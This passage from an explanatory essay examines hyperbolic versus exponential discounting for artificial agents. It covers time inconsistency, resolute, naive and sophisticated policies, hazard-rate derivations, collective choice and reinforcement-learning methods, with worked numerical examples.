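They also construct a case in which the regret almost reaches this limit. In that case, each change in the weights adds to the loss, so the same small inconsistency causes a larger loss in a longer plan. Callender gives a more harmless example, in which one person's weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and another's are 1, 0.5 and 0.24. The two may never face a choice in which the difference matters.

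### A test in software

Lamont and colleagues compared exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting in a simulated agent. They used AIμ, a theoretical agent that already knows how its environment works, so that mistakes in learning could not affect the results. Exact planning is usually too slow, so they approximated it with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating many futures. The agent looked 10 steps ahead under exponential and hyperbolic discounting and 7 under power discounting.

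At every step, the agent could collect a reward of 4 or advance along a path that gave no reward until the sixth step, which gave 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always followed the path earned 33,000, and one that always took the small reward earned 792. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

| Discounting | Setting | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
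|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | 792 | 0 |
| Exponential | γ from 0.6 to 1 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | k from 1 to 1.6 | 792 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | k = 1.8 | 792 | 200 |
| Hyperbolic | k from 2 to 3 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Power | β = 1.01 | 15,412 | 0 |

With γ = 0.5, the agent wavered between the two policies, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to errors in the search. The power agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, alternated for a while, and then followed the path consistently, as they expected from its growing horizon. With k = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then set off for the 1,000, so it never set off.

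These results illustrate procrastination well, but they don't fit Lamont and colleagues' formulas. A larger k should make a hyperbolic agent less patient, yet their agent became more patient as k rose. At k = 1.8, setting off immediately is worth 1,000/10 = 100, while collecting one more reward of 4 first is worth 4 + 1,000/11.8 ≈ 88.7. An exact planner would therefore set off at once, as it would for every k they tried. With a 10-step horizon, it would procrastinate only if k were above about 8.

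The power agent's early impatience is just as puzzling, because at age 1 it values the 1,000 at the end of the path at about 164 and seven rewards of 4 at about 10. The approximate search or an error in the code may have produced these patterns, so the experiment is weak evidence about when a discount function leads to procrastination.

The absence of reversals at most values of k doesn't contradict Strotz's theorem. According to the theorem, a hyperbolic agent will reverse its preference in some possible choice, but a particular environment may never present that choice.

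### Is inconsistency a defect?

The usual reason for thinking so is that other people can exploit it. Suppose the hyperbolic agent from the first example holds a claim to the 6 at time 5. At time 0, a trader offers to swap it for a claim to the 10 at time 7, and the agent will pay any fee below 0.25. At time 5, the trader offers to swap back, and the agent will pay any fee below 2.67. The agent ends up with its original 6, minus up to about 2.9 in fees, and the trader can repeat this with the next pair of rewards. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 would swap the 6 for the 10 but refuse to swap back, and one with γ = 0.7 would keep the 6 throughout.

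Callender replies that the trader must know that the agent will change its mind and at what prices. People rarely meet anyone who knows this about them, and he doubts that the mere possibility of a loss makes a preference irrational. This reply is less convincing for software. A trader could learn an agent's discount function from its code or by making it many small offers, and could then use the same scheme on every copy.

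Inconsistency can also hurt an agent that nobody is trying to exploit. In the gym example, the hyperbolic agent pays 1 for a membership and then goes home. It would have done better to go home at once, whichever discount function we use to judge the outcome. Strotz noticed a milder cost in his own life. He gave up interest by taking his salary over twelve months instead of nine, because the slower payments kept him from spending it too soon.

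Lattimore and Hutter give the extreme case of an agent that counts the current reward and the next one in full and ignores everything later. It can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. Since the next reward is always larger, the agent always plans to stop one step later and never collects anything. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step. Game-playing programs also often look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter note that they rarely seem to have this problem, presumably because few games reward players this way.

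Another reply is that people have good reasons to change their minds. As Callender remarks, it would be strange to buy a bright orange car today only because you wanted one ten years ago. Tastes change, and people learn and forget. But a time-consistent agent can still respond to new information, such as evidence about a risk or about its user's changing tastes. An artificial agent can also have a fixed reward function, so that only its distance from the rewards changes between time 0 and time 5.

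Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose present and future preferences conflict, as long as she takes the conflict into account. He thought it would be irrational to follow an old plan only because it was once the best one. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each with his own view of how to share it. On this view, the preference at time 0 has no more authority than the one at time 5, and we can't call taking the 6 a mistake without deciding which preference should count.

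The comparison does not justify the trading fees or the unused membership, because the agent would prefer to have avoided these losses, both before and after changing its mind. A naive agent incurs them by acting on each new preference as it arises, but a hyperbolic agent need not act that way. In *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, the preprint of his 2023 paper, Callender points out that a non-exponential discounter who "sticks to her guns" cannot be exploited. At time 5, however, she would have to turn down a reward worth 6 to her for one worth 3.33, whereas an exponential discounter can keep her plan by doing what she prefers at the time.

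## Three ways a hyperbolic discounter can act

The phrase "the optimal hyperbolic policy" is ambiguous. An agent that discounts hyperbolically can rank its plans at any given moment, but rankings from different moments can conflict, and the discount function doesn't determine which of them the agent should follow. Skalse and Abate call the agent's policy resolute if the agent keeps to the plan it made at the start, naive if it always acts on its latest ranking, and sophisticated if it chooses a plan that allows for its later changes of mind.

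Economists had drawn similar distinctions much earlier. Strotz used the word "spendthrift" for a person who fails to notice that his plans keep changing. He wrote that someone who does notice can either bind himself to his present plan or look for the best plan among those he will actually carry out. Robert Pollak explained the difference between naive and sophisticated planners more fully in 1968.

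### The gym example in full

Skalse and Abate use their gym example to show how the three differ. The rewards are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits and 0 for going home. With k = 1, the possible plans have these values at the start:

- Go home: 0
- Buy, then go home: −1 + 0/2 = −1
- Buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

The agent therefore prefers the full plan at first, but once it has bought the membership, exercising is worth −1 and going home is still worth 0.

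The resolute agent keeps the ranking it had in the first state, so it buys the membership and exercises. The naive agent buys the membership because it expects to exercise, but then goes home. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home once it reached the second state. Buying would cost it 1 and bring nothing, so it doesn't buy.

| Policy | What the agent does | Value at the start | Undiscounted total |
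|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys, exercises, enjoys the benefits | 1 | 13 |
| Naive | Buys, goes home | −1 | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | 0 | 0 |

The naive agent does worst by both measures. The sophisticated agent avoids that loss but also misses the benefits, even though at the start it would have liked to exercise.

An exponential agent buys a membership and exercises if γ is above about 0.59. When γ is between 0.53 and 0.59, the agent would exercise if it already had a membership, but exercising isn't worth the price of buying one. No exponential agent buys a membership and then leaves it unused.

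The assistant's user pays for a gym but stays at home, as the naive agent would. A sophisticated person with the same rewards and the same k would never have joined, so the assistant would see quite different behaviour from two people with the same values.

### How the definitions work

The three policies differ in the date from which the agent counts delays and in what it assumes about its own later choices.

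After n steps, a resolute agent still gives the coming rewards the weights they had at the start, d(n), d(n + 1), d(n + 2) and so on, and follows the policy with the highest value under those weights. Skalse and Abate require this after every possible history, including those the agent could reach only by accident. The agent therefore keeps its original weights but can still choose its actions in response to chance events.

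A naive agent restarts its discounting from d(0) at every step. It finds the policy that looks best from its present state and takes that policy's first action, assuming it will carry out the rest.

A sophisticated agent also starts again from d(0), but it judges each action by what it will actually do afterwards. After every history, its policy must take only actions that are best given that the same policy will make all later choices.

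Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting with γ between 0 and 1, all three definitions give exactly the ordinary optimal policies. An exponential agent keeps its plans, so the same policies are optimal whether it measures delays from the start or from now, and it never has to anticipate changing its mind.

For other discount functions, they prove that at least one deterministic policy of each type exists in any episodic MDP with a fixed limit on episode length. To find a sophisticated policy, we can begin with the states where every action ends the episode and pick the action with the highest immediate reward in each. We then move to the states before those, where we already know what the agent will do next, and continue back to the start.

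Naive and sophisticated policies can also be stationary, so that the action depends only on the current state. A resolute policy may also need to depend on elapsed time, because the best action in a given state can change with it. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, the agent reaches a state where it can have a reward of 2 immediately or 3 one step later. If the episode begins in that state, a resolute agent with k = 1 compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it arrives there after two steps, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3.

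Two sophisticated policies can also differ in value. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1/2 now or move on to a second state, where it can have 1 immediately or 2 after one more step. In the second state it is indifferent, because 2/2 = 1. From the first state, however, the 1 is worth 1/2 and the 2 is worth 2/3. If the agent breaks the tie by waiting, moving on is worth 2/3, so it should move on. If it breaks the tie by taking the 1, moving on is worth 1/2, the same as stopping immediately. Both policies are sophisticated, but the one that waits is worth a third more at the start.

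An even mixture of the two isn't sophisticated, because moving on would then be worth 7/12, yet the agent would still stop in the first state half of the time. To get a single answer, Skalse and Abate define a "canonical" sophisticated policy, which chooses with equal probability among tied actions. Here, that policy moves on from the first state, which is worth 7/12.

If episodes have no fixed limit, a stationary sophisticated policy may have to randomise. In another of their examples, the agent can set off for a reward of 100 that arrives after 29 steps, or take a reward of 1 first and then, with 99 percent probability, face the same choice again. If it will always take the 1, doing so is worth about 3.0, so setting off is better, at 3.3. But if it will set off next time, taking the 1 first is better, at about 4.1. An agent that always picks the same action in this state therefore has a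 reason to pick the other one.

### A game between successive selves

Lattimore and Hutter treat sophistication as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses only the action for that step and wants to maximise the total reward as discounted from that step. The players are the same agent at different times, but they can rank outcomes differently.

Their first example uses simple weights instead of hyperbolic ones. Player 1 weights the rewards at the first three steps by 2, 1 and 2, and player 2 weights the rewards at the second and third steps by 3 and 1. Player 1 can take 4 immediately, which it values at 8, or take 1 and pass the game to player 2, who chooses between 3 at once and 1 followed by 3. Player 1 would like player 2 to be patient, since it values the sequence 1, 1, 3 at 9 and the sequence 1, 3 at only 5. But player 2 values the immediate 3 at 9 and waiting at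 6, so it takes the 3. Player 1 should foresee this and take the 4. By player 1's weights, a naive agent would end up with 5, a sophisticated one with 8, and a resolute one with 9.

Game theorists call this kind of solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium. At every point in the game, including points the players never reach, no player can do better by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an equilibrium exists even when the game never ends, provided there are finitely many actions and rewards in the distant future add little enough to the total.

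Sophistication helps the agent from the previous section, which never collects anything because it always plans to stop one step later for a slightly larger reward (1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4). If we treat the agent at each step as a separate player, the resulting game has two equilibria. In one, the players at odd steps would stop and those at even steps would continue, so the agent stops immediately and collects 1/2. Player 1 has no reason to wait, because player 2 won't stop and player 1 gives no weight to what player 3 will get. In the other, the players at even steps would stop and those at odd steps would continue, so the agent waits once and collects 2/3.

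Player 1 prefers the second equilibrium, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that it can choose that one because it moves first. They don't think this solves the general problem of how the players should settle on an equilibrium, and they consider this problem a further reason to use a time-consistent discount function. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that consistent planning requires a refinement of subgame perfection, an additional condition that rules out some equilibria. A sophisticated agent also has to know exactly how it will discount at every later step. A designer can give software this knowledge more easily than a person can acquire it.

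### When foresight helps and when it hurts

In the gym example, foresight saves the agent the price of the membership, but it can also make an agent worse off. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows this with two stories about a person who goes to the cinema. Both stories use quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so anything immediate counts in full and anything later counts half, however long the delay. The films on the next four Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her.

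In the first story, she has to write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The report brings the same reward at work whenever she writes it. Without a bias towards the present, she would write it in week 1 and miss the worst film. The naive person compares a loss of 3 now with half of 5 next week and puts the report off. She does the same when she compares 5 with half of 8, and then 8 with half of 13, so she has to miss the best film. The sophisticated person knows she would not write it in week 3. So in week 2 she compares a loss of 5 now with half of 13 later, and writes the report. In week 1, she can safely put it off because she knows she will write it a week later.

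In the second story, she has a coupon for one of the same four films. Without the bias, she would wait for the best one, worth 13. The naive person plans to wait too, but in week 3 she prefers 8 now to half of 13 and uses the coupon. In week 2, the sophisticated person foresees that she would do the same in week 3. Waiting would then be worth only half of 8 to her, so she would take the film worth 5. In week 1 she foresees that too, so she uses the coupon on the worst film, because its value of 3 is more than half of 5.

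O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a person has to do something exactly once, a sophisticated person never does it later than a naive one with the same preferences. Sophistication therefore helps with unpleasant tasks, which people tend to put off, but often hurts with pleasant ones, which they tend to do too soon. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge the outcomes by undiscounted totals, a standard that favours the person's long-run view and that not everyone would accept.

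By this standard, even a tiny bias can cause large losses. A naive person with β close to 1 loses only a little each time she puts off an unpleasant task, but she can put it off repeatedly. A sophisticated person puts it off only once, to a date she predicts correctly. With pleasant activities, the sophisticated person is more at risk. The naive person makes a single mistake, while the sophisticated person gives in a little earlier at each step of her backward reasoning, and these small losses add up.

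Foresight can also produce behaviour that looks odd from outside. In another of their examples, a person with β = 1/2 must again choose exactly one of three options: pay 1 for nothing in the first period, take a reward of 5 with a later cost of 8 in the second, or take a free reward of 1 in the third. She would like to wait for the free reward, but she knows she would take the 5 in the second period, when it would be worth 5 − 8/2 = 1 to her and the free reward only 1/2. She therefore pays 1 for nothing. A naive person would wait, then take the 5 and lose 3 overall, which is worse than losing 1.

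In some problems, foresight makes no difference. Strotz's consumer spreads a fixed stock of goods over time, and Pollak found that if she has logarithmic utility, she consumes the same amounts whether she is naive or sophisticated. Suppose she has a stock of 11 for three periods and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. At the start, her best plan is to consume 6, then 3, then 2. In the second period, she would rather divide the remaining 5 into about 3.33 and 1.67. If she had foreseen this, she would still have begun with 6, because with logarithmic utility the later division doesn't affect how much she wants to save. A naive or sophisticated consumer therefore consumes 6, then about 3.33, then about 1.67, while a resolute one keeps to the original plan of 6, 3 and 2.

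### Commitment devices

A sophisticated agent that can restrict its later choices doesn't have to plan around them. Suppose when it buys the gym membership, it can also sign a contract with a penalty of slightly more than 1 for going home. The penalty makes going home worse than exercising in the second state, so the agent exercises and never pays it. At the start, the full plan is worth 1 and the alternative is worth 0, so the agent would pay any fee below 1 to sign. A naive agent would pay nothing because it expects to exercise anyway. A resolute agent doesn't need the contract.

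Strotz saw such arrangements throughout economic life, including insurance policies, Christmas clubs (savings schemes that people join despite low returns) and the firms that manage money for actors. He called joining the army "perhaps the supreme device open to most people", with marriage as a possible exception. A commitment device serves whatever the person prefers when she adopts it, even if that preference is impatient. A holiday loan, for example, commits her to paying later for a pleasure now.

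O'Donoghue and Rabin take the use of such devices as evidence that people are partly sophisticated, since a naive person would see no point in them. But people also keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lack today, which suggests they are partly naive too.

Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often because they face uncertainty. Their tastes and opportunities may change, so they will also pay to keep their options open. In the gym example, suppose an injury might force the agent to go home and pay the penalty after it has bought the membership. That outcome is worth about −1 − 1/2 = −1.5 at the start. If the chance of injury is above about 40 percent, the agent should refuse the contract even if it is free.

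An agent can sometimes commit itself without a contract. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a pleasant activity that is worth 6, 11 or 21 in three successive periods. If a person with β = 1/2 has to do it once, the sophisticated type takes the 6 and the naive type takes the 11. If she has to do it twice, and at most once per period, the sophisticated type skips the first period, which forces her to do it in the other two, for a total of 32. The naive type takes the 6 and then the 11, for a total of 17. With the same rewards and bias, foresight reduces the total reward when she has to do the activity once but increases it when she has to do it twice.

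### What resoluteness costs

People usually need willpower or a contract to keep to a plan they no longer prefer, but a designer can make software resolute by having it count every delay from a fixed date. Such an agent is time consistent even with hyperbolic weights (see the previous section), so it won't leave a new membership unused or pay a trader to undo a swap.

The consistency argument is therefore a good argument against naive hyperbolic discounting, but it is weaker against the other two kinds. It counts to some extent against sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, which can lead the agent to forgo plans it would have liked to follow and may not give a unique answer. It has little force against resolute hyperbolic discounting, so the case for preferring exponential discounting to that kind has to rest on the drawbacks of resoluteness.

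One drawback is that the agent's choices depend on its starting date. As with power discounting, the agent can respond differently to identical offers that come at different times. With k = 1 and daily steps, each further day reduces a reward's weight by less than 0.3 percent by the end of the first year, so the agent is steeply impatient only in its first days. It isn't obvious why those days should matter so much, or whether an assistant's starting date should be its installation, its latest major update, or the day it began to work for its present user.

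The agent also has to remember that date. After buying the gym membership, a resolute agent values exercising at 2, because it still counts time from the first state. If its software then restarts and loses the elapsed time, the agent values exercising at −1 and goes home. Anyone who could reset its clock could therefore make it reverse its plans. A designer can make the policy stationary again by including the elapsed time in the state. For daily decisions over twenty years, however, this could multiply the number of states by about 7,300.

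An exponential agent doesn't need to track how much time has passed to discount future rewards. With γ = 0.9, it exercises even if it has no record of when it bought the membership.

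## When a falling discount rate is reasonable

A resolute hyperbolic agent responds differently to identical offers depending on how long it has been running. This seems arbitrary if its clock only counts steps, but the passage of time can also be evidence. Suppose the agent discounts later rewards because they may never arrive, and it doesn't know how likely that is. Each step on which nothing goes wrong is then evidence that the risk is low, so the agent's discount rate should fall. This is the strongest case against always preferring exponential discounting.

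### Discounting as risk

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat them all. To get the most food on average, the blackbird should weight the berries by the probability that they will still be there when ripe. The discount function d(t) is then a survival probability, the probability that a reward is still available after t steps.

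The hazard rate λ measures the risk per unit of time, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. If λ is constant and the bird knows it, the weight is

d(t) = e^(−λt) = γᵗ, where γ = e^(−λ)

Exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 suits an agent that knows it has exactly a 10 percent chance of losing the reward at every step. Fedus and colleagues consider this a strong assumption in all but the simplest environments.

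### Sozou's derivation

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, analyzed the case where the risk is constant but unknown. Suppose the berries survive each step with probability 0.5 if crows are common and 0.99 if they are rare, and the bird thinks the two equally likely. The berries' chance of surviving the first step is the average, 0.745. If they are still there after ten steps, crows are almost certainly rare, and the chance of surviving an eleventh step is about 0.989. The step ratio therefore rises with delay, as it does for a hyperbolic discounter.

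To get exactly the hyperbolic function, Sozou let λ take any positive value and gave it an exponential distribution with mean k. Its density is (1/k)·e^(−λ/k), so low risks are more likely than high ones. Averaging the survival probability over all possible risks gives

d(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ

The two exponentials combine into e^(−λ(1/k + t)), and the integral of that from zero to infinity is 1/(1/k + t). Therefore

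d(t) = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Psychologists had fitted the parameter k to choices as a measure of impatience, but here it is the average risk that the agent expects at the start. Large values are therefore hard to defend, because an agent with k = 1 and daily steps should expect half of all promised rewards to vanish within a day.

Other distributions of λ give other discount functions. The broader family that Schultheis and colleagues study, 1/(1 + kt)ᵃ, comes from a gamma distribution with shape parameter a. Sozou's case is a = 1. A steady stream of rewards has infinite value when a is 1 or less, because those distributions put so much probability on risks close to zero that the expected survival time is infinite.

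The risk also has to persist. If λ were redrawn from Sozou's distribution at every step, the chance of surviving each step would be 1/(1 + k), regardless of what happened earlier. The weights would then be (1/(1 + k))ᵗ, which is exponential discounting again. Uncertainty about risk lowers the discount rate at long delays only if surviving the early steps is evidence about the risk in later ones.

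### What surviving teaches the agent

An agent that has survived s steps should revise its beliefs about λ. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the density of each possible λ by e^(−λs), the probability of surviving that long if λ is the true risk. The result is another exponential distribution, with a lower mean:

k′ = 1/(1/k + s) = k/(1 + ks)

With k = 1 and s = 5, the new value of k is 1/6. In the earlier choice between 6 at time 5 and 10 at time 7, the hyperbolic agent took the 6 because it restarted with k = 1. With k = 1/6, the 10 is worth 10/(1 + 2/6) = 7.5 at time 5, so the agent still waits. The 10 is worth 1.25 times as much as the 6, the same ratio as at the start.

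The same is true of any pair of rewards, because the updated weight of a reward t steps away is

1/(1 + k′t) = (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + t)) = d(s + t)/d(s)

These are the weights the agent assigned at the start, all divided by the same number, so they meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency. Sozou's derivation therefore supports hyperbolic weights counted from a fixed start, which is how a resolute agent discounts. It doesn't support resetting k to 1 at time 5, because an agent that does this ignores five steps of evidence.

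*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) proves a more general result. It separates the chance of receiving a reward from pure time preference, which is how the agent would discount if every reward were certain. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule is time consistent exactly when its pure time preference is exponential, whatever pattern the risk follows. If the hazard rate falls over time, such an agent's preferences on a single day look hyperbolic, but it still keeps its plans.

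The argument from risk justifies a falling overall discount rate, but the theorem implies that once the agent has allowed for risk, it must still discount exponentially or not at all. A designer could also represent risk, and the agent's beliefs about it, in the transition probabilities instead of the discount function. That would be more flexible, because some rewards are riskier than others and an agent can sometimes reduce a risk. For instance, the blackbird might chase the crows away, an option that no fixed function of delay can represent.

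Halevy's account answers some of the earlier objections to resoluteness. The natural starting date is the day the agent's exposure to the risk began, and an agent that loses track of the time since then loses evidence about the risk. Two copies of different ages may reasonably disagree about an offer if they have seen different things. But the agent needs a separate clock for each risk. An employer who has paid on time for ten years warrants a low k, but a stranger making a first promise does not.

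Whether the discount rate rises or falls also depends on the risk. Human mortality rises with age after childhood, which should make people discount more steeply as they get older. Halevy shows that learning can offset this. In his model, people differ in how frail they are, and don't know their own frailty. Each year a person survives is evidence that she is less frail than she thought, and if this evidence outweighs the effect of ageing, her estimated hazard rate falls.

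Dasgupta and Maskin use Sozou's model to distinguish two meanings of "hyperbolic discounting". The first concerns two choices considered at the same moment, such as the stranger's offers of $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow, and $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366 days. The second concerns one choice considered at two different moments. If the stranger's second offer still stands after a year, Sozou's agent has lowered k from 1 to 1/366, so it still prefers to wait the extra day for the $1.1 million.

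They even claim that the model predicts the opposite of a preference reversal. In their example, a person decides in February to spend seven hours on her tax return on 1 April, because it would take eight hours on 15 April. As April approaches, many people would want to put it off. But Sozou's agent lowers its estimate of the risk because nothing has happened to make the task go away. It therefore gives the eight hours on 15 April more weight, and should become more determined to start early.

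This is right if the two options face separate risks with the same unknown rate, because seeing both survive gives twice as much evidence about that rate. In the choice between 6 and 10, k would fall to 1/11 after five steps and the 10 would be worth about 8.5. If a single risk threatens both options, as in the calculation above, the strength of the preference doesn't change. The agent doesn't reverse its preference in either case.

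### Reversals that new information can justify

Dasgupta and Maskin explain reversals differently, by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose raspberries worth 10 to the blackbird are due to ripen on day 5, and blackberries worth 14 on day 10. The chance that either kind ripens early is 5 percentage points for each day before its due date. The crows' hazard rate is 0.1 per day, and the bird can watch only one bush at a time.

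In the model, the raspberries have an expected value of about 6.52 at the start and the blackberries 7.00, so the bird chooses the blackberries. If neither has ripened by day 4, the raspberries are worth 9.08 and the blackberries 8.75, so the bird should switch. The blackberries began with a one-half chance of ripening early, and part of that chance has now passed. The raspberries have also lost some of their chance of ripening early, but this matters less because they are due the next day anyway.

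The bird benefits from changing its mind. It is not time inconsistent, because it has learned that the berries did not ripen early. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges that suit such situations but mislead them when the dates are fixed and they learn nothing by waiting, as in many experiments. An artificial agent could calculate the probabilities directly, so it would not need the urge.

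### Averaging over interest rates

The economist Martin Weitzman applied the same averaging to the rates that governments use to judge public investments. Suppose the right rate is either 1 percent or 7 percent a year, with equal probability. A benefit 100 years away then has a weight of either e^(−1) ≈ 0.368 or e^(−7) ≈ 0.001, and the average is about 0.184. A constant rate of 1.7 percent would give the same weight. The equivalent rate is about 3.6 percent at 10 years and about 1.1 percent at 500 years. It approaches 1 percent because the 7 percent rate adds almost nothing to the average at long delays. Weitzman concluded in 2001 that the official discount rate should decline with the length of the project.

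Christian Gollier noticed that a seemingly equivalent calculation gives the opposite answer. If we average how much an investment would grow in 100 years, instead of how much a later benefit is worth now, the 7 percent case dominates and the equivalent rate is about 6.3 percent. He and Weitzman later reconciled the two methods by accounting for how people would adjust their consumption to the rate, and found that the discount rate still declines over time.

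A planner who follows this advice may not choose consistently over time. Halevy notes that an unknown discount rate leads to inconsistent choices, whereas the unknown hazard rate in Sozou's model does not. A reward's survival is evidence against a high hazard rate, but the passing of a century does not show that 1 percent was the right interest rate. Suppose a project can pay 100 in year 100 or 120 in year 110. Under today's averaged weights, the second payment is worth about 8 percent more. If planners in year 100 still consider both rates equally likely and average the weights again, they will value the 120 at about 84 and take the 100. They can avoid the reversal by learning more about the true rate or by keeping today's weights.

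### Serving several people at once

An agent that makes one plan for several people faces a similar problem, even if it is certain how each of them discounts. Suppose an assistant manages a household budget for two people, both exponential discounters, with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5. It maximises the sum of their discounted rewards, so its average weights over successive time steps are 1, 0.7, 0.53, 0.43 and so on. The ratio of each weight to the previous one starts at 0.7 and rises towards 0.9.

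The assistant can give each person a reward of 10 after five steps or 12 after six. At the start, it values these at about 3.11 and 3.28 per person, so it plans to wait for the 12. When the 10 becomes available, the 12 is worth only 12 × 0.7 = 8.4, so it takes the 10. Neither person has changed her mind, since the patient one always wanted to wait and the impatient one never did. When both rewards are far off, the impatient person values them so little that the patient person's preference effectively decides. Once the rewards are close, the impatient person values them much more, and her preference for the 10 prevails.

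Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, show that adding up people's utilities always produces a present bias if those people discount at different rates. They also asked experimental subjects to act as "social planners" for others. Three quarters of the subjects made present-biased choices and fewer than 2 percent were time consistent, although only about a third chose as if they were adding up utilities.

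Changing the method of aggregation doesn't help much. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) extends the result to every method that doesn't make one person a dictator and is Pareto efficient, meaning that it never passes over a plan that would be better for some and worse for nobody. Jackson and Yariv point out in *Collective Time Preferences* that the conflict arises even if everyone gets the same utility from the same consumption. They extend this to a single decision-maker with several "personalities".

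These results concern a shared stream of consumption. An assistant that makes separate plans for separate users can follow each user's own discount factor. For shared plans, Millner and Heal (2018) reply in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that the impossibility depends on time invariance. A group's choices can be consistent if it stops reapplying the same collective preferences at every date.

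In the household example, the assistant would keep the weights it had at the start and wait for the 12. But the impatient person's interests would count for less and less. By the fifth step, her rewards would have about a nineteenth of the weight of the patient person's. She might have accepted that at the start, when she cared little about such distant rewards, but she has good reason to object when they arrive.

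### Computing hyperbolic values from exponential ones

Fedus and colleagues turned Sozou's averaging into a learning method. Since γ = e^(−λ), an average over risks is also an average over discount factors. For k = 1, it takes a simple form:

1/(1 + t) = ∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ

The hyperbolic value of any fixed policy is therefore the plain average of its exponential values over all γ between 0 and 1. Other values of k require a weighted average. In the gym example, buying a membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits has an exponential value of −1 − 16γ + 30γ². The average over γ is −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, the same hyperbolic value as before.

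This is useful because the Bellman equation holds for exponential values but not for hyperbolic ones. Fedus and colleagues built on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of taking each action in each state and acting well afterwards. They trained one neural network to learn these estimates for many discount factors at once, then combined the estimates to approximate the hyperbolic value of each action.

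The method can go wrong when the best policy depends on γ. Ordinary Q-learning estimates an action's value for each γ by assuming the agent will then do whatever is best for that γ. In the gym example, an agent that has already bought the membership would exercise if γ is above 0.53 and go home otherwise. Averaging the resulting values for buying gives about 1.76, although no policy has a hyperbolic value above 1. The average combines values from exercising at some discount factors and going home at others, but the agent can only do one of these. In the second state, exercising has an average value of −1 and going home has a value of 0, so the agent goes home and, like the naive agent, has paid for a membership it doesn't use.

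Schultheis and colleagues object that the policy is static, so it can't change its action in a given state as time passes. A policy based on Sozou's account of risk has to make such changes, because k should fall as the agent survives.

In 2019, Fedus and colleagues tested their approach on Atari games, where it often outperformed Rainbow, a strong agent at the time. They found that learning values for several discount factors helped even without hyperbolic discounting, because the extra predictions helped train the shared network. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that an agent benefits from hyperbolic preferences.

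### Planning with a clock

Schultheis and colleagues include elapsed time in the value function. They divide the weight of every future reward by the probability of having survived until now, which is the updating rule derived above. If we leave out random movements of the state, their planning equation in continuous time is

α(t)·V(x, t) = maxᵤ [R(x, u, t) + ∂V/∂t + (∂V/∂x)·f(x, u, t)]

Here x is the state, u the action, R the rate of reward, f the speed at which the state changes, and α(t) the current hazard rate. The left side is the rate at which the agent expects to lose value to the risk. The right side is the current rate of reward plus the rate at which value grows as time passes and the state changes. The best action maximizes the right side.

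For example, with a constant reward of 1 per unit of time and weights 1/(1 + t)², the hazard rate is 2/(1 + t) and the value of the stream is 1 + t. The left side of the equation is their product, 2, and the right side is the reward of 1 plus growth in value of 1. After 10 units of time, the same stream is worth 11 times as much as at the start, because the agent now considers the risk much lower. Under exponential discounting, α is constant, and ∂V/∂t is zero unless the rewards or the dynamics depend on the date.

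For harder problems, Schultheis and colleagues approximate V with a neural network. They sample random states and times, measure the difference between the two sides of the equation, and adjust the network to reduce it. They tested this on two simulated problems and also used it to infer a discount function from behaviour.

Moghimi and colleagues (February 2026) use a clock in discrete time and also allow for attitudes to risk. Their agent works backwards from a known final step, as in the Bellman equation, but replaces γ with the step ratio for each date. In the gym example with k = 1, the ratio is 1/2 for the first step and 2/3 for the second. Exercising is worth −16 + 30 × 2/3 = 4 in the second state, and buying the membership is worth −1 + 4/2 = 1 in the first. The agent therefore buys the membership and exercises, as the resolute agent did.

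A risk-averse agent can't choose by average return alone, so this one learns the whole distribution of possible returns. It also keeps a running total of its rewards so far, rescaled at each step to match the current weights. The total matters because an agent that has already secured a large reward may accept more risk than one that has nothing yet. Moghimi and colleagues call this total the stock, and prove that working backwards in time with the date and the stock finds an optimal policy for a broad class of attitudes to risk.

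In a direct comparison, their agent reached high returns faster than Fedus and colleagues' method and performed better overall. They also report notable improvements on Atari games. Both methods allow non-exponential discounting, so the comparison is evidence for letting the policy depend on time, but it doesn't show whether hyperbolic discounting is better than exponential.

Their method needs a known final step. For tasks without one, they propose that the agent follow its general discount function and attitude to risk up to a chosen horizon, then switch to an ordinary exponential policy that ignores risk. They prove a limit on how much value the agent can lose through this approximation.

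## How well hyperbolic discounting describes people

An agent that faces an unknown risk can have good reason to discount at a falling rate, but this doesn't tell us whether people do. Researchers have put forward three different findings as evidence that they do:

- A hyperbola fits people's valuations of delayed rewards better than an exponential curve.
- People's valuations imply a lower yearly discount rate for longer delays.
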